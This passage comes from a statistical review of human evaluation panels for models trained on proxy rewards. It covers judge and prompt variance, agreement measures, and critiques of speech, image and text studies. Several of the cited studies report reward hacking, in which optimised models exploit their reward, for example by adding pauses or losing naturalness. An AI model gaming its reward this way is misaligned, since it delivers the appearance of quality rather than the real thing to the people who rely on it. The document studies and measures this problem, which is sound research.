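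With very few human votes, even a gain of that size may not appear. Chen and colleagues took three pairs of chatbots with 414 to 494 human votes each, hid 90% of the votes, and combined the remaining 41 to 49 per pair with votes from GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2. The 90% confidence intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points in width. The standard formula gives about 24 to 26 points for the human votes alone, so the automatic votes brought no visible gain in precision.

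The correction did prevent serious errors. In 1,000 random splits of the data, the 90% confidence interval from the automatic votes alone never contained the win rate from the full set of human votes for three of the six combinations of judge and chatbot pair. The corrected intervals contained it about 90% of the time, as they should. A developer with thousands of automatic votes therefore has a good reason to collect some human ones, even if the automatic votes do little to reduce the number of people needed.

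The method works only if people vote on a random sample of the same pairs. Human votes on older models can't correct a judge's bias towards the optimised model. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions also require researchers to choose the pairs without regard to earlier votes. It develops a version for rankings that lets researchers use earlier votes when choosing pairs.

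A researcher could use the proxy reward as the automatic judge without biasing the result. But if the optimised model has learned to exploit the reward, the model's output will get the higher reward in nearly every pair. Then a_rest and a_sample are both close to 100%, the correction is close to zero, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human votes.

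## Why few judges or few prompts limit the result

Eight judges who all vote on the same 30 prompts cast 240 votes, but a researcher learns much less from these than from 240 independent votes. A judge who likes bright colours will favour the more colourful model on many prompts, so that judge's 30 votes partly repeat one preference. If the optimised model happens to produce a garbled image for one prompt, all eight judges will probably vote against it because of the same chance failure.

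### Judge variance and prompt variance

Suppose the judges are a random sample of the people whose preferences matter, the prompts are a random sample of the requests the model will receive, and every judge votes once on every prompt. With J judges, P prompts and no ties, the variance of the observed win rate is

σ_J²/J + σ_P²/P + σ_e²/(JP)

| Term | Source of the variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
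| σ_J²/J | Some people choose the optimised model more often than others do | More judges |
| σ_P²/P | The optimised model does better on some prompts than on others, partly through luck in the outputs it produced | More prompts |
| σ_e²/(JP) | A judge has a particular liking for one output, or makes a slip | More of either |

Suppose judges' personal win rates have a standard deviation of 0.10, so that about two thirds of judges are within 10 percentage points of the average. Suppose also that the win rates of individual prompts have a standard deviation of 0.20. A vote between evenly matched models has a total variance of 0.25. Subtracting the judge variance (0.01) and the prompt variance (0.04) leaves σ_e² = 0.20.

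| Judges | Prompts | Votes | Standard error (points) | Independent votes with the same standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 13.4 | 14 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 8.3 | 36 |
| 3 | 300 | 900 | 6.1 | 68 |
| 8 | 30 | 240 | 5.8 | 73 |
| 8 | 300 | 2,400 | 3.8 | 170 |
| 30 | 30 | 900 | 4.3 | 132 |

Three judges who vote on 300 prompts cast 900 votes, but give a slightly less precise result than eight judges who cast 240. With three judges, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.10/√3 = 0.058, however many prompts the researcher adds. With that standard error, the study has 90% power only if the true win rate is at least 69%.

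The 0.10 is an assumption, and the real figure will depend on the task. The three people in the study by Weng and colleagues had win rates between 83% and 85%, which suggests a much smaller spread. But they were all connected to one team, and three people can have similar win rates by chance.

### The design effect

Survey statisticians express the loss from repeated voting as a *design effect*, the factor by which it multiplies the variance:

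1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of votes per judge and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same judge. In the example, ρ is the judges' share of the total variance, 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. With 30 votes per judge, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.04 = 2.16, so 240 votes give the same precision as 240/2.16 ≈ 111 independent votes.

This formula accounts only for repeated judges, so it fits a study in which every judge sees different prompts. If all eight judges see the same prompts, votes on the same prompt are also correlated. That correlation is 0.04/0.25 = 0.16, which adds 7 × 0.16 = 1.12 and brings the total to 3.28. Dividing 240 by 3.28 gives the 73 in the table.

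Even a correlation of 0.04 between votes from the same judge matters, because its effect grows with every vote the judge casts. Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes 263 independent votes. With this correlation, it takes about 568 votes from 19 judges if each judge votes on 30 prompts that no other judge sees, and about 1,300 votes from 13 judges if each votes on 100 such prompts.

### What one judge's votes support

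One judge's votes can show how often that judge would choose the optimised model on similar prompts. A significant result, such as 21 wins on 30 randomly chosen prompts, is reasonable evidence that this judge prefers the optimised model.

A result from one judge doesn't show that other people share the preference. In the example, if people on average choose each model equally often, about one person in six still has a personal win rate of 60% or more. With 1,000 prompts, the margin of error for the judge's own win rate falls to about 3 points, but the margin for the win rate among people in general is still about 20 points. That 20-point margin also depends on the assumed spread of 0.10, because one judge's choices can't show how much people differ.

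### Prompts are a sample too

A small set of prompts can be as unrepresentative as a small group of people, but researchers often forget this about prompts. The psychologist Herbert Clark made the same argument about words in 1973. Suppose an experimenter finds that people read 20 chosen nouns faster than 20 chosen verbs. Testing more people on the same 40 words can establish that these nouns are easier than these verbs, but not that nouns are easier in general, because the experimenter may have picked easy nouns. Clark called this mistaken generalization the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", because the analysis treats the chosen words as if they were the whole language.

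Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, say that Clark profoundly affected how researchers analysed such studies, and discuss common misconceptions about Clark's critique. *Taking advantage of between- and within-participant variability?* describes two tests that researchers often run, both derived from Clark's proposal, one using each person's average over the items and the other using each item's average over the people.

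Passing both tests does not show that a result holds for new judges and new prompts together. Suppose the eight judges and 30 prompts in the example produce a win rate of 61%. The standard error is 4.6 points in the test on judges' averages, which omits the prompt term, and 4.7 points in the test on prompts' averages, which omits the judge term. The 11-point margin over 50% is significant in both. Including all three terms raises the standard error to 5.8 points, and the margin is no longer significant.

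Westfall, Kenny and Judd showed in 2014 that when every participant responds to the same items, adding participants usually doesn't bring power close to 100%. Power approaches a ceiling that depends on the sample of items and can be low. In the example, with a true win rate of 60%, eight judges and 30 prompts give a power of about 40%, compared with 87% for 240 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges would raise the power with 30 prompts only to 78%, so a researcher who wanted 90% would have to add prompts.

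Brain-imaging studies have the same problem. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* observes that most researchers would distrust a comparison between two groups of five very different people, yet many routinely compare equally small sets of stimuli. Repeating a study on the same prompts doesn't show whether the result holds for others, so *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends drawing a new and often larger set. The prompt term doesn't apply if the model will only ever receive the tested prompts.

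### False positives from repeated voting

Treating every vote as independent produces too many significant differences. Steen and Markert (2021) measured how many in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*. They had 60 crowd workers rate the coherence and repetitiveness of summaries from four programs and of human-written reference summaries. From these ratings, they estimated how much scores varied between workers and between documents. They then simulated studies of equally good systems, with 100 documents per study and three ratings per summary.

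A correct test should give a significant result in 5% of such studies. Ordinary tests did so in about 40% when the same three people rated everything, and in about 8% with 60 people. With the variances in the example above, treating 300 votes from three judges on 100 prompts as independent gives a false-positive rate of 39%, close to the rate for three raters.

Readers often can't tell whether a published result has this problem. Steen and Markert surveyed 95 human evaluations of summarisation programs from 2017 to 2019, and 58 did not state how many people took part. Of the 37 that did, 25 used five or fewer. In Card and colleagues' survey of rating studies, 28% of experiments omitted the total number of workers. "Three votes per prompt" can mean three people who judged everything or hundreds who each judged a little, so a report needs to give the total number of judges as well as the number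 of votes per prompt.

### More prompts or more votes per prompt

A researcher collecting 240 votes from eight people can show all of them the same 30 prompts or give each person a different 30. In the example, giving each person different prompts reduces the standard error from 5.8 to 4.7 points. Steen and Markert found the same advantage in their data. For a given number of ratings, samples with one rating per summary reproduced the full study's scores at least as well as samples with several, and usually better. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) had shown that such designs have more power when the total number of responses is fixed.

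Card and colleagues recommend more workers per item, which need not contradict Steen and Markert's results. Card and colleagues simulated adding votes, while Steen and Markert redistributed a fixed number. Extra people help in either case, but it is better to give them new prompts than old ones, apart from a few shared prompts for measuring agreement.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) recommended far more ratings per item in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, but for a different task. They studied tests of how closely a model's answers match human labels, such as ratings of how toxic a comment is. They used statistical distributions fitted to seven datasets, including tweets, product reviews and conversations with chatbots, to simulate human ratings, a model that answered exactly as people do, and a second model whose answers differed slightly.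 They then varied the number of items and ratings to see when a test could tell the models apart.

One metric Homan and colleagues used was the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's rating and the human average for each item. When the difference between the models was medium, the smallest total number of ratings that gave a significant result ranged from 2,000 to 100,000. For six of the seven datasets, the best way to divide that total was 100 ratings per item, the highest number in those results. They conclude that a test using this metric with 1,000 items needs at least 25 ratings of each item.

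The metric needs this many raters because a small panel can make even a perfect model look inaccurate. Suppose people are evenly divided on whether a comment is toxic, and a perfect model predicts 50%. Three raters can produce only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the model will seem off by 25 percentage points on average. Adding more comments of this kind doesn't reduce that error, because absolute errors can't cancel out. With 100 raters per comment, the average error falls to about 4 points.

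A second metric, Wins, counts the items on which one model is closer to the human average than the other. Homan and colleagues conclude that this metric benefits more from extra items. Their results support this when the difference between models is largest. In that case, Wins never needed more ratings per item than the absolute error did and usually needed fewer. At the medium difference, the best number of ratings per item was 100 for both metrics in six datasets.

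The best way to divide ratings between items and raters also depended on the metric in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), which covers categorical labels. For every dataset, at least one metric could separate the models with no more than 1,000 ratings, almost always with more than ten per item. Summarising that work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items for checking whether a model matches the majority answer and more raters for capturing the full range of opinion.

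These simulations ignored the fact that one person usually rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this with three datasets that identify each rater. In one of them, DICES, 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers resampled the ratings both by keeping each person's ratings together across conversations and by drawing raters separately for each conversation. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the metric, the p-value was 0.045 when they kept each person's ratings together and 0.019 when they did not.

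In a second dataset, groups of raters each labelled a batch of 20 social media comments. When accuracy was the metric, accounting for the batches raised the smallest sufficient budget from 500 ratings to 2,500. The researchers tested only certain budgets, and none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the real increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. For mean absolute error, the best number of ratings per item rose from 9 to 20 in this dataset and from 40 to 100 in DICES.

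A win rate is an average of votes, so a small study estimating one should spread its votes over many prompts and as many people as possible. Ten or more votes per pair make sense when the researcher wants to know how opinion divides on particular outputs, for example whether most people slightly like a new visual style or some admire it and others dislike it.

### Measuring agreement between judges

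Researchers often report how far judges agree, corrected for the agreement that chance would produce. *Cohen's kappa* does this for two judges:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which they gave the same answer, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance if each voted at random but kept their own proportions of wins, ties and losses. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

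Ties can make kappa misleading. Take two judges with the same taste, one of whom calls ties much more readily:

| | Second judge: win | Second judge: tie | Second judge: loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: win | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| First judge: tie | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| First judge: loss | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 10 | 100 |

They give the same answer on 60 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32, so kappa is 0.28/0.68 = 0.41. They never choose opposite outputs, and the choices of each give a win rate of 75% excluding ties, so the modest kappa comes entirely from their different thresholds for a tie.

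*Krippendorff's alpha* works for any number of judges and allows for missing votes. It is

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the votes were shuffled. The researcher chooses how serious each kind of disagreement is. If every mismatch counts equally, alpha for the table is 0.35. If wins, ties and losses score +1, 0 and −1, and disagreement is the squared difference, then a win against a loss counts four times as much as a win against a tie, and alpha rises to 0.61. The same votes therefore produce 0.35, 0.41 or 0.61, and a coefficient means little unless the report says how it treated ties.

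Kappa can also be low because nearly every pair is a tie. If two judges each call 90 ties, 5 wins and 5 losses in 100 pairs, and agree on 84 of them, kappa is only 0.14, because chance alone would produce 81.5% agreement. This could easily happen on an axis like safety. Printing the full table of joint votes avoids the problem.

Low agreement can arise because some raters are unreliable or because attentive people like different things. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* attributes it largely to unreliable raters and proposes a method that reduces their influence. Two of its authors worked for a company that sells evaluations of rater quality, though this doesn't make the explanation wrong.

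Judges can agree little about individual outputs and still produce a very stable overall result. In the study by Steen and Markert, agreement between judges, measured by alpha, ranged from only 0.18 to 0.43. Yet when they repeatedly split the data into halves with no people or documents in common, the systems' average scores in the two halves had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98. Individual differences largely averaged out because each half contained many people, but they would average out less well in a panel of three. If half the population likes a new style and half dislikes it, three randomly chosen judges will all be on the same side a quarter of the time, and their unanimous result will badly misrepresent people in general.

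Showing judges the same pair more than once helps to separate taste from carelessness. Judges who repeat their own choices but disagree with one another probably have different tastes, and excluding the minority would remove real opinions from the result.

### Analyses that allow for judges and prompts

The simplest sound analysis is to calculate each judge's win rate and treat those few numbers as the data. This allows for differences between judges, but its conclusion applies only to the prompts in the study. When separate groups judge separate blocks of documents, Steen and Markert similarly suggest averaging within each block, which gives independent results that an ordinary test can handle.

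A *mixed-effects model* allows for judges and prompts at once. For decisive votes, it can take the form

log(q/(1 − q)) = β + u_j + v_i

where q is the probability that judge j chooses the optimised model on prompt i. The constant β is the general preference, u_j is how far the judge departs from it, and v_i is how far the prompt does. The model assumes that the u and v values come from two bell-shaped distributions and estimates how wide each is. If β is clearly above zero, the preference should extend to new judges and new prompts. An ordered version can include ties by adding thresholds, much as the Rao–Kupper model does.

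For studies that collect ratings, Barr et al. (2013) advise including every kind of variation the design allows. Steen and Markert follow this advice by allowing for differences between people in how harshly they rate and which system they prefer. Pairwise comparisons largely remove differences in harshness, but differences in preference remain and limit what a small panel can show.

A *two-way bootstrap* resamples both judges and prompts, and doesn't assume bell-shaped distributions. A program randomly draws as many judges as the study had, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws prompts the same way, then calculates the win rate from the votes for every combination of drawn judge and prompt. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the win rates gives a confidence interval. Pandita and colleagues resampled DICES this way when they kept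 each rater's answers together.

Both methods become unreliable with very few judges. Suppose three judges vote on so many prompts that only the differences between judges matter, and their win rates are 55%, 60% and 65%. Every bootstrap sample then has an average between 55% and 65%, so the interval seems to rule out 50%. The correct calculation uses the t distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a spread estimated from only three people. It multiplies the standard error of 2.9 points by 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96, giving an interval from 48% to 72%, which does not rule out an even split.

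A mixed-effects model has to use the same three people to estimate how much personal win rates vary across the whole population of judges. If those rates are normally distributed, the true spread could plausibly be anything from half to six times the observed spread. The estimate can also be zero, which leaves differences between judges out of the model. With 30 prompts and the variances assumed above, this would happen in about a third of studies with three judges and about a tenth of studies with eight.

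A small panel can instead take a range of plausible spreads from larger studies, as Card and colleagues did in their simulations, and show how the conclusion depends on them. For three judges, 30 prompts and an observed win rate of 65%, the variance formula gives these intervals:

| Assumed standard deviation between judges | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 52% to 78% |
| 0.10 | 49% to 81% |
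| 0.15 | 45% to 85% |

The result is significant only if people differ very little in how often they choose the optimised model. Without evidence of this, a researcher can still report that these three judges preferred it.

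## What published small panels established

A panel of a few people can establish a preference if the preference is strong enough. The panel in the speech study by Shin and colleagues was large enough to show that training on transcription error had made the voice less natural, but far too small to show that a later model was better than the starting model.

### Converting ratings into win rates

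The 27 listeners in that study heard two anonymous recordings at a time and chose the one with more natural pitch and phrasing, or a tie. Shin and colleagues published Elo ratings instead of counts of wins and losses. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of D points corresponds to a win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The starting model's rating of 1150.1 is 396.4 points above the optimised model's 753.7, which gives a win rate of 91%. Elo calculations normally count a tie as half a win, so the starting model's share of the decisive votes would be higher.

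Shin and colleagues then tried to improve the starting model without an automatic reward. In each of three rounds, people compared 200 pairs of recordings, and the model trained directly on their choices. The model from the second round received the highest rating in the study, 1190.1. This was 40 points above the starting model, which corresponds to a win rate of only 56% against it.

The 596 votes come to only about 17 for each of the 36 pairs of systems, but the ratings also draw on indirect evidence, because each system took part in about 132 votes. If the votes were independent, the gap between two systems would have a standard error of roughly 50 points:

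| Comparison | Gap in points | Implied win rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model over optimised model | 396 | 91% | 85% to 95% |
| Second-round model over optimised model | 436 | 92% | 87% to 96% |
| Second-round model over the best commercial system | 143 | 70% | 56% to 80% |
| Second-round model over starting model | 40 | 56% | 41% to 69% |

The true intervals are wider, because each listener voted about 22 times and votes from the same listener are not independent. If this doubled the standard error, the 396-point gap would still be about four standard errors from zero, but the lead over the best commercial system would no longer be significant.

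The 17 or so direct votes on each pair lead to the same conclusion. A system needs 13 wins out of 17 for a significant result. A true win rate of 91% would produce a significant result 98% of the time, but a true win rate of 56% would do so only 7% of the time. Detecting a 56% win rate reliably would take about 800 decisive votes on a single pair, more than the study collected on all 36 pairs.

The 40-point lead is also the best result of three attempts. If all three rounds had produced models exactly as good as the starting model, the highest-rated one would still have led by about 30 points on average. The other two models scored 1096.5 and 1064.2, both below the starting model, and the three averaged 1117.

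Shin and colleagues conclude that training on people's choices restores the variation in pitch that listeners like. Their data support this relative to the model trained on transcription error, but don't show an improvement over the starting model. The starting model also had a lower error rate than the second-round model (2.90% against 3.60%).

The result is also limited because listeners were asked only about pitch and phrasing. Shin and colleagues trained another version with an added reward for sounding like the target speaker. Its error rate rose to 42.6%, but listeners still rated it 125 points above the version with an error rate of 2.2%. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how well people could understand the speech, and the study established a large loss on only one quality that the reward ignored.

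### When a similar reward improved speech

Panels of ten listeners per language gave more favourable results for almost the same reward. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model called CosyVoice2 with a reward that combined transcription error and the speech recogniser's confidence in the intended text. (This is a different Liu from the one who led the Flow-GRPO study.) The formula and weights were the same as those of Shin and colleagues. Native speakers of Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean then rated the naturalness of 30 samples per language from 1 to 5.

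The optimised model scored significantly higher in all four languages. In English, its average rating rose from 4.22 to 4.43. A reward based on transcription error alone also raised ratings significantly in every language except Chinese, though by only 0.04 points in English.

The published margins of about 0.06 points are roughly what 300 independent ratings would give, but these ratings came from ten people. If the benefit varied between listeners with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, that variation alone would give a margin of error of 0.14 points. The English gain of 0.21 would remain significant, but the gain of 0.04 would not.

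Liu and colleagues also trained Llasa-1B, the model Shin and colleagues built on. Its error rate fell from 7.73% to 1.30% in Chinese and from 4.95% to 2.17% in English, but listeners' ratings of naturalness did not improve significantly. The paper doesn't print those ratings, so readers can't tell whether they ruled out a useful gain or just failed to show one. This experiment is the closest match to the Korean one, and it produced neither a clear gain in naturalness nor the collapse that Shin and colleagues found.

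Several differences could explain the contrast:

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Amount of training | Liu and colleagues used 4,000 sentences and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Shin and colleagues used 1.6 million prompts and report no such penalty. |
| Type of model | In CosyVoice2, a separate component that the training left unchanged adds acoustic detail. Llasa has no such component. |
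| Second part of the reward | Liu and colleagues rewarded the recogniser's confidence in the text. Shin and colleagues describe theirs as the likelihood of the generated speech, which could favour flat, typical delivery, though their conclusion links it to the recogniser. |
| Question | Overall naturalness can improve when a mispronounced word disappears. Pitch and phrasing need not. |
| Format | A monotone clip may earn a respectable rating on its own and still lose to a livelier one in a direct comparison. |

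Language alone probably doesn't explain the ratings, because Korean listeners also preferred the optimised CosyVoice2. The size of the fall in error doesn't explain them either. Llasa's error fell most, but its naturalness didn't improve significantly, while CosyVoice2's Chinese error fell only from 1.41% to 1.07% and its ratings still improved.

The amount of training seems the most likely cause, since light training can help before heavy training does harm. But neither study varied it while holding everything else fixed. To test this directly, researchers could save several versions from one long training run and have the same listeners judge each one's overall naturalness and pitch.

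Other speech studies make it seem less likely that the Korean result was an accident. *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (2025), a survey, reports that reinforcement learning made Seed-TTS speak more slowly and distinctly, but less naturally. In *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026), researchers trained a model to speak in character. People rated its style at 3.18 before reinforcement learning. Rewarding only low transcription error produced the lowest error rate, 0.78%, but reduced the style rating to 2.33. Adding a reward for style raised the rating to 3.58. When style was the only reward, the model repeated meaningless sounds and its error rate passed 50%.

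### Eight older listeners and a voice that paused too much

After training on a reward, people can also reject the result for lacking the quality that the reward was supposed to capture. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a Cantonese voice that older adults would like. This Han is not the one who led the image study with a single judge.

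Healthcare professionals recorded 125 texts twice, once as they would speak to an older person and once in the style of a newsreader. A reward model learned to score the first style higher, and the researchers combined its score with a reward for correct pronunciation. The starting model had already learned to imitate the professionals' recordings.

Eight people aged 66 to 83 then rated ten utterances from each system on a scale from 1 (definitely dislike) to 5 (definitely like). The starting model averaged 3.55 and the optimised model 2.70. The optimised model had learned to imitate slow, careful speech by adding pauses. Its recordings contained an average of 11.5 seconds of silence, compared with 5.4 seconds in the professionals' recordings. Its pronunciation was also worse than the starting model's. In a published example, the reward model scored a professional's recording at 2.7 and two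 generated versions at 3.5 and 3.7.

Han and colleagues repaired the reward by repeatedly retraining it on the speech model's own output, so that it gave exaggerated imitations lower scores. The final model averaged 3.78. They conclude that the repair reduced reward hacking and produced speech that older adults prefer.

The fall from 3.55 to 2.70 is about six standard errors if the 80 ratings per system are independent. It would still be about three if repeated ratings from the same people doubled the standard error. The change in silence also supports the result because it is a measurable reason for the dislike. Eight people rating ten utterances were enough to show that the original reward had failed.

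The final model's gain of 0.23 points over the starting model is less well supported. The paper reports it as significant after a Holm correction, and reports p-values below 0.01 for two larger differences. If those p-values are corrected, they can't come from the eight listeners' averages, because even unanimous agreement among eight people gives an uncorrected p-value of 0.0078, which the correction would raise above 0.01. In that case, the test must have treated individual ratings or utterances as the sample, so its result doesn't show that other older adults would agree.

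### An image comparison without the starting model

A panel can also have a clear preference that doesn't show whether training helped. In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise PickScore, using their own method and two rivals, GRPO-Guard and DiffusionNFT. Eight evaluators, who didn't know which method had made which image, judged images from a pool of 30 prompts on visual quality, match to the prompt and aesthetic preference.

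The new method received 51.4% of the preferences, GRPO-Guard 29.4% and DiffusionNFT 19.2%. Xu and colleagues write that the results suggest the new method's reward gains "do not merely reflect numerical over-optimization".

The comparison can't establish this, because all three options were optimised models and people might prefer the starting model to any of them. This is worth testing because Mao and colleagues found that training a similar model on PickScore lowered its judged image quality.

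Pooling the three questions hides further information. The paper doesn't give the number of votes. If every evaluator answered every question for every prompt, there were 720 answers. The following invented results would produce the published shares:

| Question | New method | GRPO-Guard | DiffusionNFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 90 | 110 | 40 |
| Visual quality | 140 | 51 | 49 |
| Aesthetic preference | 140 | 51 | 49 |
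| Total | 370 (51.4%) | 212 (29.4%) | 138 (19.2%) |

The new method loses to GRPO-Guard on matching the prompt but still wins easily overall. Two of the three questions concern appearance, so appearance makes up two thirds of the total.

The panel does support a narrower claim, that judges preferred the new method to the rival methods. Among answers that chose either the new method or GRPO-Guard, the new method received 64%. If judges and prompts vary as much as the earlier examples assumed, eight judges and 30 prompts give a standard error of about 6 points, so 64% is a little over two standard errors above an even split. The lead over DiffusionNFT is stronger, with the new method receiving 73%.

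PickScore and the human evaluators may have ranked two rival methods in opposite orders, which would be a warning about the reward. Xu and colleagues describe their method's PickScore as comparable to DiffusionNFT's and higher than the other baselines'. Yet the evaluators chose GRPO-Guard more often than DiffusionNFT, by 29.4% to 19.2%. This is a disagreement only if the judged images came from models with that order of rewards. Even then, with eight evaluators, the lead is too small to be sure of it.

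### A large improvement in face shapes

*Sculpting NeRF Geometry* (Moore, Gong and Hodgkinson, 2026) compared an optimised model directly with its starting model and found a preference large enough for a small panel to establish. The study used EG3D, which generates a face as both a picture and a three-dimensional shape. The pictures look realistic, but the shapes often have grooves and bumps.

An attempt to collect rankings from several people did not produce a stable preference. The lead researcher later ranked batches of shapes, and a reward model learned from the best and worst in each of 4,346 batches. To test the effect of training on this reward, 17 people compared versions of 40 faces generated before and after it, with the option of preferring neither. Both versions of each face came from the same random input, which removes much of the chance variation between them.

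Of 680 answers, 506 favoured the optimised model, 141 favoured the starting model and 33 favoured neither. The win rate is 78% and the net preference is +0.54. Moore and colleagues conclude that people overwhelmingly prefer the new shapes, and report a large effect size, a Cohen's h of 1.135. This measure compares two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p₁) − 2 arcsin(√p₂)

The effect size was calculated from the shares of answers favouring the optimised model (0.744) and the starting model (0.207). Comparing these shares roughly doubles the effect, because each vote for one model is a vote the other can't receive. Comparing the win rate of 0.782 with an even split of 0.5 gives a Cohen's h of 0.60. By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

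A panel of this size can still easily detect a preference this large. About 33 independent decisive votes would be enough to detect a 78% win rate with 90% power. With the same assumed variation between judges and prompts as before, the standard error for 17 judges and 40 faces is about 4 points, so the win rate is more than six standard errors above one half. A few enthusiasts can't account for the result either, because however the votes were distributed, at least 10 of the 17 people must have chosen the optimised model's shapes more often than the starting model's.

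In describing the user study, the researchers don't mention randomising positions or explain how they chose the 40 faces. Position bias alone is unlikely to produce a 78% win rate, but selecting favourable faces could. On a separate set of 100 faces, the proxy reward rose for every face. Of two reward models from other research groups, one scored the new version higher for 77 of the same faces and the other for only 39. Because these automatic scores conflicted, the human votes helped to settle whether the new version was better.

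FID, an automatic measure of how far generated pictures differ from real photographs (lower is better), rose from 4.09 to 6.66 after training with the reward. It rose to 5.34 when the researchers repeated the training without the reward, so the reward accounts for about half of the increase. The panel judged only the shapes, so the study can't show whether people would notice this loss of picture quality.

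*Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) used a similar paired design. For each of 40 captions, the trained and untrained models generated clips with the same random seed. Listeners could choose "no preference", and the planned analysis was a bootstrap over both captions and listeners.

### Text studies that changed more than the reward

In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025), fifteen participants compared pairs of answers to medical exam questions, one from the small language model Llama 3.2 and one from a version of it trained on worked reasoning and then on a new reward. They gave 150 judgements and could also answer "Both" or "Neither". They chose the trained version more than five times as often as the original, a win rate above 83%.

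Participants strongly preferred the trained version, but this doesn't show that the reward caused their preference. Training on worked reasoning could have produced much of the gain, and only a comparison with the model at that intermediate stage would separate the two effects. Participants also judged format and reasoning in a single question, so they may have preferred a tidier layout. They didn't vote separately on whether the medical answer was correct.

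The researchers tested whether all four options were equally likely, which does not show whether people preferred one model to the other. Suppose 15 people had made 150 judgements, with 15 for each model, 105 for "Both" and 15 for "Neither". The chi-square test would strongly reject equal use of the four options, even though the two models had won equally often. A sign test on the judgements that chose one model over the other would test for a preference.

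In *RARE* (2026), five computer science students compared video scripts from two models trained on different rewards. Three students judged each of the 60 pairs. By majority vote, one model won 38 pairs and the other won 13, with nine tied or unresolved. Counting each of those nine as half a win gives the first model a win rate of 70.8%, with a 95% interval from 60.0% to 80.8%. *RARE* concludes that the human judgments support the winning model's advantage in overall script quality.

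The votes are good evidence about these students' preferences between the two reward designs. But both models had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the votes don't show whether either writes better scripts than the starting model. Five students from one field also can't represent the wider audience for videos.

Leaving out unclear pairs can make a result look much stronger. Dropping the nine unclear pairs from the script study would raise the score only from 70.8% to 74.5%, because there are few of them. But *MR-FlowDPO* (2025), a study of generated music, used agreement among five annotators to filter out ambiguous pairs before calculating win rates. Suppose each annotator independently chooses the optimised model 60% of the time, and the researcher keeps only pairs on which at least four of the five agree. The win rate on those clearest pairs would be 79%, which overstates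 how often an ordinary listener prefers the model.

Pooling comparisons from different stages of training can also hide changes in human preference. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), two authors judged 200 pairs of responses drawn from versions saved throughout training. The optimised versions beat the reference responses in 70.0% of comparisons according to one author and 71.5% according to the other, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. This is evidence that the automatic judge was roughly right on average. But a model that won 85% early in training and 55% late would also average 70%, so the pooled figure can't show whether people liked the outputs less as training continued.

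### The panels compared

The table includes two studies from earlier sections: the image study with one author as judge, and the text study with 150 pairs. In the table, each rating counts as one vote.

| Study | Judges | Prompts | Votes | Axes | Tie option | Claim the data support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues, Korean speech | 27 | Test set of 50 phrases | 596 | Pitch and phrasing, in one question | Yes | Training on transcription error made the voice much less natural in pitch and phrasing |
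| Liu and colleagues, speech in four languages | 10 per language | 30 per language | About 300 per model and language | Overall naturalness | No, ratings | A similar reward made CosyVoice2 slightly more natural to these listeners |
| Han and colleagues, speech for older adults | 8 | 10 | About 80 per system | Overall liking | No, ratings | Training on the original reward made these listeners like the voice much less |
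| Xu and colleagues, images | 8 | 30 | Not reported | Three, pooled | Not reported | Evaluators probably preferred the new method to two rivals |
| Moore and colleagues, face shapes | 17 | 40 faces | 680 | Shape | Yes | People strongly preferred the optimised model's shapes on these faces |
| *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, medical answers | 15 | Medical exam questions | 150 | Format and reasoning, in one question | "Both" and "Neither" | Participants preferred the trained version, for reasons that may not include the reward |
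| *RARE*, video scripts | 5 | 60 | 180 | Overall quality | Ties or unresolved pairs | These students preferred one optimised model to another |
| Han and colleagues, images with lettering | 1 | 30 | One per pair and axis | Text accuracy and visual quality | Yes | One author generally preferred the new method's visual quality |
| Weng and colleagues, text | 3 | 150 | 450 | Overall | Yes | Three team members preferred the optimised model's responses |
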